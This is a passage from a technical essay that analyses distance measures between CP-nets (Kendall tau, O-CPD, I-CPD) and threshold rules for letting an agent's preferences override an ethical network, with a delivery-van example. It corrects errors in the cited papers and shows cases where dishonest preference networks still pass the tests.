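The same failure occurs in the delivery networks, but only at a lower value of $p$. E and P1 disagree about route and speed, and $E_R$ lies between them. The unnormalised distance from E to P1 is $10 + 10p$, while the distances from E to $E_R$ and from $E_R$ to P1 are each $4 + 10p$. With $p = 0.1$, the direct distance is 11 and the total distance through $E_R$ is 10.

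Loreggia and colleagues use $p = 0.5$ in their experiments without arguing for it. Wicker's master's thesis at North Carolina State University, *Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets* (2006), provides an argument for this value. The thesis is about matching people with similar interests on social networks, and it applies a distance that Kenneth Bogart had derived from seven axioms. Under one of these, the "change of mind" axiom, reversing all your preferences must count as the same distance as first dropping them and then adopting the opposite ones. For a single pair this means $1 = p + p$, so $p$ must be 0.5. Bogart proved that only one distance satisfies all seven axioms, and it is twice the unnormalised KTD at $p = 0.5$.

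The axiom may not suit ethics, because it places an agent with no view about lying exactly halfway between one that disapproves of lying and one that approves of it. A designer who thinks approval is much worse than indifference can't express this by lowering $p$, because the triangle inequality would fail.

### Putting the distance on a scale from 0 to 1

A raw count grows with the number of features, so a threshold of 9 would not mean the same thing for networks of different sizes. Loreggia and colleagues therefore divide the count by the number of pairs that at least one of the two networks ranks. For E and $E_R$ there are 24 such pairs, so the distance is 9/24 = 0.375.

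Wicker divides by a fixed total instead, which for the delivery networks amounts to dividing by all 28 pairs. The difference matters most for networks that are completely opposed. E and its full reversal disagree on all 19 pairs that E ranks. On the fixed scale their distance is 19/28, or 0.68, and with nine features and no arrows the same comparison gives only 0.15, because most pairs are unranked. Dividing by the pairs that at least one network ranks gives 1 in every case. (*CPMetric* describes the divisor as the number of outcomes. This must be a slip, since E and $E_R$ would then be 9/8 apart.)

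Dividing a metric by a fixed number always gives another metric, but dividing it by a number that varies from pair to pair, as here, may not. Loreggia and colleagues don't address this problem. A short argument shows that the normalised KTD does satisfy the triangle inequality.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two networks and $C$ the detour. Write $c$ for the unnormalised distance between $A$ and $B$, $n$ for the number of pairs that at least one of them ranks, and $t$ for the number of pairs that only $C$ ranks. Neither denominator on the detour can exceed $n + t$. The two numerators add up to at least $c$ on the pairs that $A$ or $B$ ranks, plus $2p$ for each pair that only $C$ ranks. So

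$$d(A,C) + d(C,B) \;\ge\; \frac{c + 2pt}{n + t} \;\ge\; \frac{c + t}{n + t} \;\ge\; \frac{c}{n} = d(A,B).$$

The second step uses $p \ge 0.5$, and the last uses the fact that $c$ is never larger than $n$.

### How hard is it to compute?

The obvious way to compute KTD is to compare all pairs of outcomes in both networks. Twenty features give about 550 billion pairs, and each may require a dominance test.

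If neither network has arrows, the pairs can be counted without listing them. Suppose $k$ of the $m$ preferences differ. Then $(3^k - 2^k)\,2^{m-k}$ pairs are reversed and $(3^{m-k} - 2^{m-k})\,2^k$ are ranked the same way. Each network ranks $3^m - 2^m$ pairs in total, so the number ranked by only one network follows by subtraction. For E and P1, $k = 2$ and $m = 3$, which gives 10 reversed pairs, 4 ranked the same way and 10 ranked by only one network, so KTD is 15/24 = 0.625.

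Arrows might make the problem hard. Loreggia and colleagues state that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even decide whether KTD is zero. (P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP.) Their proof relies on an earlier result about deciding whether two CP-nets induce the same order.

This hardness result can't apply to the networks the paper studies, which are acyclic and have no redundant arrows. Each row of a table directly ranks some pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. If two such networks differ in any row, they rank at least one pair in opposite orders, so KTD is zero only if the tables are identical. A program can check this by reading the tables. According to the paper's introduction, the distance is zero only when the two networks have the same structure and tables. The hardness result must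 therefore apply to a wider class of networks, such as those with cycles.

Computing KTD when it isn't zero is the more useful problem, and Loreggia's group conjecture that it is intractable too. They leave open whether this is so for *O-legal* networks. Two networks are O-legal if they share an ordering O of the features in which no feature depends on a later one. Their reason is that dominance is NP-complete when the number of paths between features is polynomially bounded, and they put the number of paths in an O-legal network at no more than $n - 2$ for $n$ features. That bound is wrong, because if every feature depends on all the earlier ones, the number of paths from the first to the last doubles with each feature added.

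The conjecture may still be right. Every acyclic network is O-legal with itself, so dominance remains hard in this class. But the conjecture needs a proof that a fast way to compute the distance would also give a fast way to decide dominance.

### O-CPD: completing both rankings in the same way

Since the exact distance may be too hard to compute, Loreggia and colleagues define two approximations that a program can compute from the tables. The first, O-CPD, is for O-legal networks. It linearises both partial orders by the same rule and takes the ordinary Kendall tau distance between the resulting linear orders.

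The rule works like a dictionary. To rank two outcomes, go through the features in the order O until you reach one on which they differ, then use that feature's table. The outcomes agree on everything earlier, so they select the same row. With the order R, S, D, network E becomes

$$rsd \succ rsd' \succ rs'd \succ rs'd' \succ r'sd \succ r'sd' \succ r's'd \succ r's'd'.$$

The program can calculate the distance without writing out these lists. It first *normalises* the tables so that each feature has the same parents in both networks. For example, speed depends on the route in the conditional version of P1 but not in E, so the program gives E's speed table two identical rows, one for each route. This doesn't change the order that E represents.

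It then looks for rows that differ and counts the pairs each one reverses. Suppose that a row differs for a feature with $q$ parents and $f$ features after it in O. The row decides pairs of outcomes that agree on the $m - 1 - f$ earlier features, and it fixes the values of the $q$ parents, which leaves $2^{m-1-f-q}$ combinations. Each of the two outcomes can then take any values on the $f$ later features, giving $2^{2f}$ possibilities. The product is $2^{f+m-1-q}$, so

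$$\text{O-CPD}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{diff}} 2^{\,f_j + m - 1 - q_j}}{2^{m-1}(2^m - 1)}$$

where diff is the set of differing rows and the denominator is the total number of pairs.

E and $E_R$ differ only in the single row for route, which has no parents and two features after it. This difference reverses $2^4 = 16$ of the 28 pairs. P1 also reverses speed, which adds $2^3 = 8$ pairs, for a total of 24. In the conditional version of P1, only one of the two speed rows differs, which adds 4 pairs instead of 8, for a total of 20.

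O-CPD is a metric as long as the order O stays fixed. Most of its metric properties come from the Kendall tau distance. Two different CP-nets also can't have the same linearisation, because every row that differs between their preference tables reverses the order of at least one pair of outcomes. The group also uses O-CPD to justify a rule for voting with CP-nets, which matters when several people supply the principles.

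### I-CPD: dropping the common order

Two people may structure the same decision differently. If speed depends on the route in one network and the route depends on speed in the other, no ordering suits both, and O-CPD is undefined. The second approximation, I-CPD, needs no common ordering. It also normalises the tables. This may now create cycles, but they cause no problems because the program only compares rows.

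A differing row directly reverses $2^{m-1-q}$ pairs, the ones that differ in that feature alone. I-CPD multiplies this by $2^c$, where $c$ is the number of the feature's *children*, the features that depend on it. The reason is that a parent's preference also decides many pairs in which the child's value changes as well, as the route's does in the conditional version of P1. The formula is

$$\text{I-CPD}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{diff}} 2^{\,m-1-q_j+c_j}}{\sum_{j \in \text{all rows}} 2^{\,m-1-q_j+c_j}}.$$

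This denominator differs from the one printed by Loreggia and colleagues, which has one term per feature instead of one per row and can push the distance above 1. For example, if there are two features with an arrow from the first to the second, and every preference is reversed, the first feature's row contributes 4 and the second feature's two rows contribute 1 each, so the numerator is 6. The printed denominator is 4 + 1 = 5, which gives a distance of 6/5. Summing over rows gives 6/6 = 1, the correct distance for a full reversal. Without arrows, every feature has one row, and the two versions agree.

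All three measures can now go side by side. $E_D$ is a network that reverses only the preference for a truthful record.

| E compared with | KTD ($p = 0.5$) | O-CPD (order R, S, D) | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E_R$ (only the route reversed) | 9/24 = 0.375 | 16/28 = 0.571 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| $E_D$ (only the record reversed) | 9/24 = 0.375 | 4/28 = 0.143 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| P1 (route and speed reversed) | 15/24 = 0.625 | 24/28 = 0.857 | 8/12 = 0.667 |
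| P1, conditional version | 13.5/26 = 0.519 | 20/28 = 0.714 | 10/16 = 0.625 |

I-CPD is closer to KTD than O-CPD is in all four rows. Its largest error is in the last row, where it counts the short route at a legal speed and the detour at an illegal speed as a reversed pair. E does not rank these two outcomes, so the pair adds only half as much to KTD as a reversal would.

Loreggia and colleagues also state that I-CPD is a metric, with the proof omitted for space. The delivery networks are a counterexample, because they violate the triangle inequality. The distance from E to $E_R$ is 1/3, and the distance from $E_R$ to the conditional version of P1 is 2/16, since one speed row differs. These add up to 0.458, which is less than the direct distance of 0.625 in the table. The inequality also fails with the printed denominator, which gives 0.476 for the detour and 0.714 for the direct distance.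 It fails because the arrow from route to speed raises the weight of the route in some comparisons and not in others. This doesn't affect an agent that only compares one preference network with one ethical network, but it does mean that an unknown distance can't be bounded by adding the distances through a known network.

### Why the feature order matters only for O-CPD

KTD and I-CPD both place $E_R$ and $E_D$ at the same distance from E, but O-CPD places $E_R$ four times as far from E as $E_D$. This difference comes from the order of the variables, not from anything about routes or records. With the order D, S, R, the two O-CPD distances swap.

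KTD compares the partial orders, and I-CPD uses only the tables and the arrows, so neither refers to O. O-CPD ranks each incomparable pair by the earliest feature in O on which the two outcomes differ. The first feature in O determines the order of slightly more than half of all pairs, so a disagreement about it alone gives a distance above 0.5. With $m$ features, the last one determines the order of only one pair in every $2^m - 1$, so reversing the last preference when there are nine features changes O-CPD by about 0.002.

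E has no arrows, so all six orders of its features are equally legitimate. The O-CPD between E and P1 is 0.857, 0.714 or 0.429, depending on which order the designer picks. The average over all six is 0.667, which equals the I-CPD, as it always does for networks without arrows. Loreggia and colleagues point out that O-CPD may vary with the order, but their formula gives no basis for choosing one. In an ethical network, the choice amounts to a ranking of duties. Putting honesty last makes approving of false records count as a minor deviation, although E doesn't rank honesty below the other duties.

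Dependencies between features can justify the weighting. Wicker worked through a network of three features in which the second depends on the first and the third on the second. Reversing the first, second or third table produced a network at a distance of 30, 18 or 10 from the original, out of a possible 56. Converted to KTD, these distances are 15/28, 9/28 and 5/28. O-CPD gives 16/28, 8/28 and 4/28, which is very close. Here the graph allows only one order of the features and leaves only one pair of outcomes unranked. I-CPD does worse on this network, giving 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It assigns the same distance to the first two reversals, although the first is larger.

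### How large can the error be?

O-CPD and KTD can count a pair differently only if at least one network leaves it unranked. For each such pair, O-CPD may count up to 1 too much or $p$ too little. The number of these pairs therefore limits O-CPD's error, apart from the effect of the different denominators.

Loreggia and colleagues argue that networks without arrows have the most incomparable pairs, since each arrow adds comparisons. The direct count for $m$ two-valued features is

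$$2^{m-1}(2^m - 1) - 3^m + 2^m,$$

the total number of pairs minus the ranked ones. It gives 9 for three features and 55 for four. The paper's own formula is a nested sum that comes to 15 for three features, apparently because of a misprint. Changing $m-1$ to $m-i$ in its last binomial coefficient restores 9 and 55.

The bound is too loose to be of much use, as the paper acknowledges. For $E$ and $E_R$, 14 of the 28 pairs are incomparable in at least one network, so the error can be as large as about half the scale. In a single network with nine features and no arrows, 85 per cent of pairs are incomparable.

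### What the simulations found

The authors therefore ran experiments. Lacking real data, they generated 1,000 CP-nets uniformly at random for each number of features from 2 to 9. All features had two values. In CP-nets with up to six features, a feature could depend on as many others as the graph allowed. In larger ones, it could depend on at most five. They set $p = 0.5$ in KTD.

For networks with nine features, KTD took about 33 seconds per pair, while the approximations took 27 milliseconds, making them roughly 1,200 times faster. KTD was faster for the smallest networks because the approximations spend time normalising the tables.

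To test accuracy, they drew three networks and asked which of the second and third was closer to the first. O-CPD disagreed with KTD in about 9 per cent of cases and I-CPD in about 13 per cent, and these rates changed little as the number of features grew. Two simple baselines did significantly worse. Each recorded only whether the networks agreed on each table row, then applied either cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. The baselines ignore how many pairs a row affects, so the comparison suggests that the weights in O-CPD and I-CPD improve accuracy.

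The test is strict about ties, since it counts an error when KTD has a tie that the approximation breaks in either direction, as O-CPD does with $E_R$ and $E_D$. Such ties are probably much rarer among random networks than among tidy hand-made ones.

The paper's introduction says that the approximation's *average* error is never more than 10 per cent, but its list of contributions says that the approximation is never more than 10 per cent away from the true distance. The second claim is false, because O-CPD is 52 per cent too high for E and $E_R$ and 62 per cent too low for E and $E_D$.

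Even the first claim is weaker than it sounds. The reported measure is the mean of

$$100 \times \frac{\text{KTD} - \text{approximation}}{\text{KTD}},$$

which keeps the sign of each error, so overestimates cancel underestimates. The two errors just mentioned average out at under 5 per cent. For networks that are not O-legal, the mean for I-CPD settles at around 7 per cent. The authors say that it is higher for O-legal networks, and their chart for those has a scale running to 25 per cent, which suggests that some of the means exceed 10.

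*CPMetric* offers a better check, because it reports the mean *absolute* error of I-CPD, where nothing cancels. On the scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.058 for networks with three features and fell steadily to 0.037 for seven. How large is this compared with a typical distance? With $p = 0.5$, reversing one of two networks turns a distance of $x$ into $1 - x$, so randomly drawn networks are 0.5 apart on average. The errors are then about 12 and 7 per cent of the average distance. So 10 per cent is a fair description of I-CPD's typical error, though not of its largest. (The paper's neural network is more accurate still.)

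My main worry about these results is that they come from random networks. Random networks tend to be far apart, with distances clustered around the middle of the scale, and *CPMetric* reports difficulty collecting examples near the ends. An agent that follows its own preferences when they are close enough to the ethical ones needs the measure to be accurate at small distances, where the simulations have the least data. Ethical networks written by people may also have far fewer arrows than random ones, and therefore more unranked pairs.

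### Measures that compare something else

O-CPD requires both networks to share an ordering because it must complete them in the same way. A shared ordering isn't necessary if people state the order of importance themselves. A *lexicographic preference tree* records how the features rank in importance and which value of each is better. Both can depend on the values of more important features. The tree compares two outcomes at the first feature on which they differ, so it always gives a complete ranking.

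In *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, Li and Kazimipour compute the exact Kendall tau distance between two such trees. In each tree, exactly one node determines which of two given outcomes is preferred. For every pair of nodes, one from each tree, the algorithm calculates how many outcome pairs the two nodes order in opposite ways, without listing those pairs, and adds up the results. The trees can order features differently by importance, and features can have more than two values.

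The drawback is that the trees leave nothing unranked. Suppose two trees both contain E's three preferences, one with the order R, S, D and the other with D, S, R. They disagree on 8 of the 28 pairs, although the two people agree about every duty and differ only about which duties matter more. E can't express this disagreement. The trees capture a designer's view about priorities and provide an exact distance, but a designer who has no such view must invent one.

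Another line of work adds hard constraints. Alkhiri and Mouhoub, in *Constrained CP-nets Similarity*, propose two measures for networks in which some combinations of values are forbidden. One counts the features on which the best permitted outcomes differ, averaging over all combinations if there are several best outcomes. For E and P1 without constraints this gives 2, since $rsd$ and $r's'd$ differ in route and speed. The other is the share of single-feature comparisons on which the networks agree, so 1 means identical. For E and $E_R$ it is 8/12, which is exactly 1 minus I-CPD. (The paper's own example prints 0.167, the share of comparisons that differ, where its formula gives 0.833.)

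The second measure requires both networks to have the same graph and the same constraints, which is a strong demand when one represents tastes and the other ethics. It then leaves the constraints out of the count. Two networks that differ only in how they rank forbidden outcomes would therefore score as less similar, even though the difference can never affect a decision. The first measure accounts for the constraints, but finding the best permitted outcomes is NP-hard.

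Two networks may have different features, as when only the company's network includes music. Loreggia and colleagues leave this case for future work, but Wicker had already handled it for the exact distance. He copies the smaller network's order for each combination of values of the missing features, and leaves outcomes in different copies incomparable. E would get one copy with music and one without, with neither ranked above the other. This fits the idea that ethics involves no preference about music, but every preference the company has about music then adds to the distance.

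Wicker also saw that his method took exponential time, and sketched a faster one that counts 1 for each feature or arrow added and each table row reversed. He suggested giving more weight to important features but didn't show that the result would agree with the exact distance. O-CPD and I-CPD can be seen as two answers to that problem, with different weights.

All these pairwise counts give a reversal at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top, which matters for decisions. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) compares choices instead. For every possible menu of options, it takes the best options under each ranking and counts those that are best under only one of them. If the first ranking is $a \succ b \succ c$, swapping $a$ and $b$ changes the choice from two menus, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. Swapping $b$ and $c$ changes it only from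 $\{b,c\}$. The first swap therefore produces twice the distance of the second, while the Kendall tau distance is 1 for both.

This seems closer to what an agent needs to know, since it will have to choose from some menu. But the number of menus grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, which grows exponentially with the number of features. The delivery agent's eight outcomes already give 255 menus, and nine features would give $2^{512} - 1$. KTD only requires checking each pair of outcomes, so it remains the more practical reference, even though it gives little information about which option the agent would choose.

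## How does the agent decide when its own preferences may rule?

The agent needs a rule that turns the distance between the two networks into an action. Rossi and Mattei describe one in a single paragraph, which comes down to three steps:

1. Measure the distance between the preference network and the ethical network.
2. If it is within the network threshold, take the best outcome in the preference network.
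3. If it isn't, go down the preference order from the top and stop at the first outcome that is close enough to the ethically best one. The decision threshold sets how close that is.

The system may enforce the result or only suggest it. A later book chapter by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, in *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, proposes using distance in the same way and takes the ethical principles from the agent's community.

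The search in step 3 always ends, because the preference order includes the ethically best outcome, which is at distance zero. At worst, the agent chooses that outcome.

Step 2 doesn't check the outcome. An agent that skipped it and always ran step 3 would never end up further from the ethically best outcome than the decision threshold allows, so step 2 can only make the agent more permissive. Step 2 is convenient because the designer compares the networks only once, and an agent that passes can then act on its preferences without consulting the ethical network again.

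### How far apart are two outcomes?

KTD, O-CPD and I-CPD compare whole networks, so step 3 needs a separate distance between outcomes. Rossi and Mattei set the decision threshold over "distances between decisions of the two CP-nets" but don't define such a distance. According to cartabinaria's *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, student notes on a lecture that Loreggia gave in March 2021, the agent looks for a less preferred decision whose distance from the optimal ethical decision is below the second threshold. The notes don't include a way to measure that distance either, and a student's notes are weak evidence of what Loreggia intended.

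Both thresholds could also be read as limits on the distance between CP-nets. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, in *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, treat a course of action as a third CP-net and ask whether it is closer to the user's preferences or to the ethical constraints. But this would require turning every possible action into a CP-net, and the paper doesn't explain how to do that.

The simplest candidate for the distance between two outcomes is the number of features on which they differ. For the delivery agent's ethical network, E, this is the number of duties an outcome breaches. The example below uses this distance, but another reasonable distance leads to a different decision.

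### The delivery agent's compromise

Take E and the company's original preferences, P1, with a network threshold of 0.3 and a decision threshold of one differing feature. The KTD between the networks is 0.625, the I-CPD is 0.667, and the O-CPD is at least 0.429 whichever feature order the designer picks. P1 therefore fails the first test on every measure, and the agent starts down its preference order. With the features in the order R, S, D, the search goes like this:

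| Place in P1's order | Outcome | What the agent would do | Features that differ from $rsd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $r's'd$ | speed past the school, file a truthful record | 2 |
| 2 | $r's'd'$ | speed past the school, file a false record | 3 |
| 3 | $r'sd$ | pass the school at a legal speed, file a truthful record | 1 |

The agent accepts the third outcome. The company keeps its short route and gives up the speeding, which looks like a sensible compromise.

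If speed comes before route, in the order S, R, D, the first two candidates are the same, but the third is $rs'd$, which also differs from $rsd$ in one feature. The agent then takes the detour and speeds. P1 leaves $r'sd$ and $rs'd$ incomparable because each gives the company one of the two things it wants, and E does so because each breaches one duty. Only the feature order decides between them. Three of the six possible orders put route before speed and lead to the school street, and the other three lead to speeding on the detour.

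The agent can always reach the same outcome as the search by a shortcut. It goes through the features in the chosen order, giving each one its preferred value and counting departures from the ethically best outcome. Once it has made as many departures as the decision threshold allows, it gives every remaining feature its ethical value. This can be far quicker. With twenty features, no arrows, a conflict on every feature and a threshold of one, the literal search goes through 524,288 outcomes, while the shortcut takes twenty steps. The shortcut also makes the effect of the order easier to see. The agent gets its way on the first few conflicts in the list and gives in on the rest, so whoever lists the features decides, perhaps unknowingly, which conflicts those are.

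A more careful procedure would collect all the outcomes within the decision threshold and keep those that no other acceptable outcome beats in P1. Here that leaves $r'sd$ and $rs'd$. A system that only gives advice could show a person both. An autonomous agent would still need a reason to pick one, but the designer would know that the reason was missing. However, this procedure needs dominance tests, which can be slow when the network has many arrows.

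The distance between outcomes can also change the compromise. For example, the agent might measure how many places an outcome lies below the best one in E's linearised order, and accept any outcome up to two places down. With the order R, S, D still used for both networks, $r'sd$ is four places down, so the agent rejects it. It then considers $rs'd$, which is two places down, and speeds on the detour after all.

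The network threshold is no easier to interpret, because even with normalised distances, the same threshold is stricter for small networks than for large ones. Without arrows, two networks over three features can only have a KTD of 0, 0.375, 0.625 or 1, so only identical networks pass a threshold of 0.3. With nine features, reversing one preference gives a KTD of 0.26, which passes. If the designer uses O-CPD, the feature order affects this test too. At a threshold of 0.5, P1 passes if the record comes first, and the agent speeds past the school without reaching step 3.

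### What does conforming cost the agent?

It would be hard to persuade people to use a procedure like this if it made decisions much worse from their point of view. The abstract of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports an experiment in which decision quality, judged by the subjective preferences, "does not significantly degrade" when the agent conforms to the ethical principles. The abstract doesn't give the number or kind of networks, the thresholds, the measure of quality or the size of the loss. The version in the conference proceedings is one page long and has a different abstract, which doesn't mention an experiment. Loreggia and colleagues repeat the claim in their paper on metric learning, again without data, so readers can't check it from any of these accounts.

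The experiment probably used simulated networks, as Loreggia and colleagues did in the same year to test their distance measures. A hand calculation gives some idea of what such an experiment would be likely to find. In this calculation, the ethical network is fixed and has no arrows, and every preference network without arrows is equally likely, so preferences conflict with ethics on each feature with a probability of one half. The loss is the number of features on which the agent wanted something else.

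| Features | Decision threshold | Average loss | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 21% |
| 9 | 1 | 3.5 | 39% |
| 9 | 3 | 1.6 | 18% |

In the first row, half of the possible preference networks lose nothing, because they conflict with ethics on at most one feature, which the threshold allows. Whether the loss is "significant" depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of nine in the last row, the loss would be zero, but the ethical network would have no influence. A result about preference quality therefore means little without a measure of how far the chosen outcomes fell short ethically, and the abstract doesn't include one.

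The measure of quality matters about as much. Suppose that preferences conflict with ethics on all nine features and the decision threshold is one. The agent gets its way on only one feature out of nine, which seems a heavy loss if quality is measured by counting features. The loss looks smaller if quality is measured by rank, because that one feature comes first in the order and the chosen outcome therefore stands 256th out of 512 in the agent's linearised preferences.

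Simulated networks can show how long the procedure takes and how the loss changes with the thresholds, the number of features and the number of arrows, but not how often people's preferences conflict with their duties. Real preferences probably agree with ethics on more than half of the features, since most companies do want truthful records, and this would make the loss smaller than in a simulation. But the conflicts may involve the features that people care about most. A randomly generated "ethical" network also has no ethical content, so swapping the labels on the two networks would give an equally good test case. Even a full report of the experiment would therefore leave open whether anybody would find the compromises acceptable.

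### Merging, strict priority and filtering

There are at least three other ways to combine the two models. For E and P1, they give these results:

| Method | Outcome chosen | What the designer must supply besides the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds (0.3 and one feature) | $r'sd$ or $rs'd$, depending on the feature order | both thresholds, a distance between outcomes, a feature order |
| Merging, with priority to the moral order | $rsd$ | a rule for resolving contradictions |
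| Strict lexicographic priority | $rsd$ | nothing |
| Filtering out false records and speeding past the school | $r'sd$ or $rs'd$, left open | a list of prohibitions |

Rossi's 2016 slides list *merging* as a research question, including what properties the combination should have, but don't give an algorithm. There are two natural ways to build one.

The first method merges the preference tables, keeping the ethical preference for each feature that has one and using the agent's preference otherwise. E has a preference about every feature, so the merged network is identical to E and the company's preferences have no effect. They would count only for a feature such as music in the van, if the designer had left its ethical table empty.

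The second works on the outcomes, keeping every ranking in E and using P1 for the pairs that E leaves unranked. P1 ranks five of E's nine incomparable pairs, and two more follow from combining the rankings, so the merged order covers 26 of the 28 pairs. The best outcome is still $rsd$, so the additions matter only when $rsd$ isn't available. One of them ranks speeding past the school above driving well but filing a false record, partly because the company prefers short, fast trips. The merged order can't be written as a CP-net over these three features, so the agent would also lose the compact notation.

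Merging outcome by outcome can also produce contradictions. Suppose a doctor ranks soup above sausages and has no view on salad, while the patient prefers sausages to salad and salad to soup. Each of the patient's two preferences is compatible with the doctor's advice on its own. But if the merged order includes both, soup ranks above sausages, sausages above salad, and salad above soup. The merging rule has to drop one of the patient's preferences, and the doctor's advice doesn't help to choose which.

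*Strict lexicographic priority* avoids this. The agent finds the ethically best outcomes first and uses its preferences only to choose among them, so it never compromises between the two. If the ethical priorities form an ordinary CP-net, acyclic and with complete tables, there is exactly one best outcome and the preferences have no effect. They matter only if the designer leaves some ethical tables empty.

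Suppose the designer deletes the duty to avoid the school street, so that the ethical network covers only speed and honesty. Then $rsd$ and $r'sd$ are both ethically undominated, the company prefers the second, and the agent passes the school at a legal speed. The two thresholds gave the same decision with the order R, S, D, but here the designer has had to specify which duty the company's preferences may override. That seems better to me than leaving the choice to the feature order, although it removes the duty even on trips where the company has no interest in the short route.

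Another advantage of strict priority is that worse preferences can't lead to a more ethical choice, because preferences never affect how ethical the choice is. Rossi's slides propose a monotonicity condition for group decisions, under which the collective choice should become more moral if an individual moves to a more moral preference order. The two-threshold procedure can violate the same condition for a single agent. If the network threshold is 0.65, measured by KTD, P1 passes and the agent speeds past the school. A company with worse preferences, which also wants false records, is at a distance of 1 and fails. Its agent then has to search for a compromise and ends up passing the school at a legal speed with a truthful record, which is more ethical than the delivery under P1.

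*Filtering* applies the hard constraints that Loreggia and colleagues suggested for duty-based ethics, then lets the agent choose among the remaining outcomes by preference. In one of Rossi's examples, a robot butler has to make dinner, finds nothing in the fridge and should not cook the cat. A filter always rules out cooking the cat. A decision threshold might allow it, because the meal could differ from the ethically best dinner in only one feature, the main course.

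The decision threshold is a kind of filter. A threshold of one feature permits only $rsd$, $r'sd$, $rs'd$ and $rsd'$, so it permits a false record on an otherwise lawful trip. A designer who listed the permitted outcomes by hand might well object to that one, but the threshold limits only the number of breaches.

Hard constraints don't rank the forbidden outcomes, so filtering gives the agent no guidance when every option is forbidden, as with the terminal that can file only false records. This is fine for a van that can stay in the depot, but worse for a car already on the motorway, which has to do something. A ranking would help it choose the least bad violation.

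The methods suit different kinds of priority, and many decisions involve more than one kind. In their 2018 paper on distance, Loreggia and colleagues mention a hiring committee whose preferences over candidates have to be measured against both guidelines and laws on diversity. A choice can be close enough to a guideline, but an unlawful appointment is unlawful however closely the committee follows the guidelines. Feasibility constraints, which the group also lists among the external priorities, are all-or-nothing too, since a road is either open or closed. A designer could use the laws and feasibility constraints as a filter and apply the two thresholds to the guidelines, with step 2 also restricted to permitted outcomes. The shortcut through the features would then no longer be safe, because an early choice might leave no permitted way to fill in the rest, and the agent would have to search.

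## Does a small distance guarantee an ethical decision?

Rossi and Loreggia describe the procedure as a way to reach decisions that comply with the ethical principles and stay close to the individual's preferences. The experiment in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* didn't test whether decisions comply with the principles, because it measured them only against the preferences. A few constructed cases show that the claim fails. These cases use the delivery agent and its ethical network, E, with figures again calculated by hand. Unless stated otherwise, the agent measures O-CPD with the features in the order R, S, D, and acts on its preferences if the distance is at most 0.2.

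### A dishonest network passes and a harmless one fails

Suppose a company wants lawful driving but prefers false records, perhaps because it bills by the hour. Its network, P2, is $E_D$, which differs from E only in reversing the preference for a truthful record. With the record last in the order, the O-CPD is 0.143, so P2 passes. The agent then chooses the best outcome in P2, $rsd'$, and files a false record on every trip.

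More features make this worse. With ten features, reversing the last preference gives an O-CPD below 0.001, and a designer is unlikely to set a threshold low enough to detect the reversal.

A second company agrees with E as long as the van takes the detour. If the van ever has to use the school street, the company wants it through quickly and the trip kept out of the records. This is network P3:

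$$r \succ r' \qquad r: s \succ s',\; d \succ d' \qquad r': s' \succ s,\; d' \succ d$$

The differing row for speed reverses four pairs of outcomes and the differing row for the record reverses two. The O-CPD is therefore 6/28 = 0.214, so P3 fails, even though P3's best outcome is $rsd$, the same as E's.

Failing does P3 no harm here, because the agent then searches its preference order for a compromise, and the first outcome it examines is $rsd$, at distance zero. The agent still checks the outcome after a false alarm, but not after a false pass.

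P2 shows that passing the network test doesn't make later decisions safe, so the test loses its appeal of sparing the agent any later checks. The test also doesn't save time over the search on a single decision. Sweeping through the two networks to find their best outcomes and comparing those outcomes feature by feature takes less work than computing O-CPD. The search isn't a complete safeguard either, because a decision threshold of one feature would let P2's agent keep its false record.

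P2 slips through because O-CPD gives so little weight to the last feature. KTD and I-CPD would both stop it at 0.2. A third company gets past all three measures. It wants lawful driving and, in general, truthful records. But a legal trip by the detour is slow, and when the parcel arrives late for that reason, the company wants the record to hide it. In its network, P4, the record depends on route and speed:

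$$rs: d' \succ d \qquad rs',\; r's,\; r's': d \succ d'$$

The other preferences are the same as in E.

| Network | Best outcome | KTD ($p = 0.5$) | O-CPD | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (always prefers a false record) | $rsd'$ | 9/24 = 0.375 | 4/28 = 0.143 | 4/12 = 0.333 |
| P3 (misbehaves only on the school street) | $rsd$ | 8.5/26 = 0.327 | 6/28 = 0.214 | 4/24 = 0.167 |
| P4 (falsifies after a slow, lawful trip) | $rsd'$ | 2.5/22 = 0.114 | 1/28 = 0.036 | 1/20 = 0.050 |

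P4 is closest to E on every measure, but its agent files a false record on every ordinary trip, since it always drives lawfully when it can. Its O-CPD of 1/28 is the smallest possible above zero for three features. It corresponds to one swap in the linearised order, in this case between the top two outcomes. With ten features, the same kind of swap would give an O-CPD of 1/523,776.

### Features on which ethics takes no position

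Now suppose honesty is the only ethical principle. The ethical network, H, ranks $d$ above $d'$ and has empty tables for route and speed. Calegari and colleagues use empty tables for features on which a community has expressed no preference. H therefore ranks only the four pairs of outcomes that differ in the record alone.

A company with unconditional preferences about all three features ranks 19 pairs, including those four. If it wants truthful records, it agrees with H on all four but also ranks 15 pairs that H leaves unranked, so its KTD is 7.5/19 = 0.395. If it wants false records, its KTD is 11.5/19 = 0.605. The truthful company obeys the only duty there is, yet it is further from H than the dishonest P2 is from E, because its preferences about matters that ethics leaves open increase its KTD.

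With ten features, nine of them ethically open, the obedient company's distance is 0.496 and the disobedient one's is 0.504. Only a threshold between those values would separate the two companies. Changing the penalty $p$ doesn't widen the gap. O-CPD and I-CPD avoid the problem only by requiring full tables, which would force the designer to invent an ethical preference about routes.

Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok raise a related objection in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*. Under the standard distance, someone who swaps the second-best and worst options in a ranking of four is exactly as far from that ranking as someone with no preferences at all.

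The simplest fix is to measure the share of pairs ranked by the ethical network that the preferences reverse. The obedient company then scores 0 and the disobedient one scores 1. This measure isn't symmetric, so it isn't a metric, but the agent doesn't need symmetry because it only has to check the preferences against the ethics. The fix doesn't help with P4, which reverses only one of the 19 pairs that E ranks.

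### Distance between orders and difference in choices

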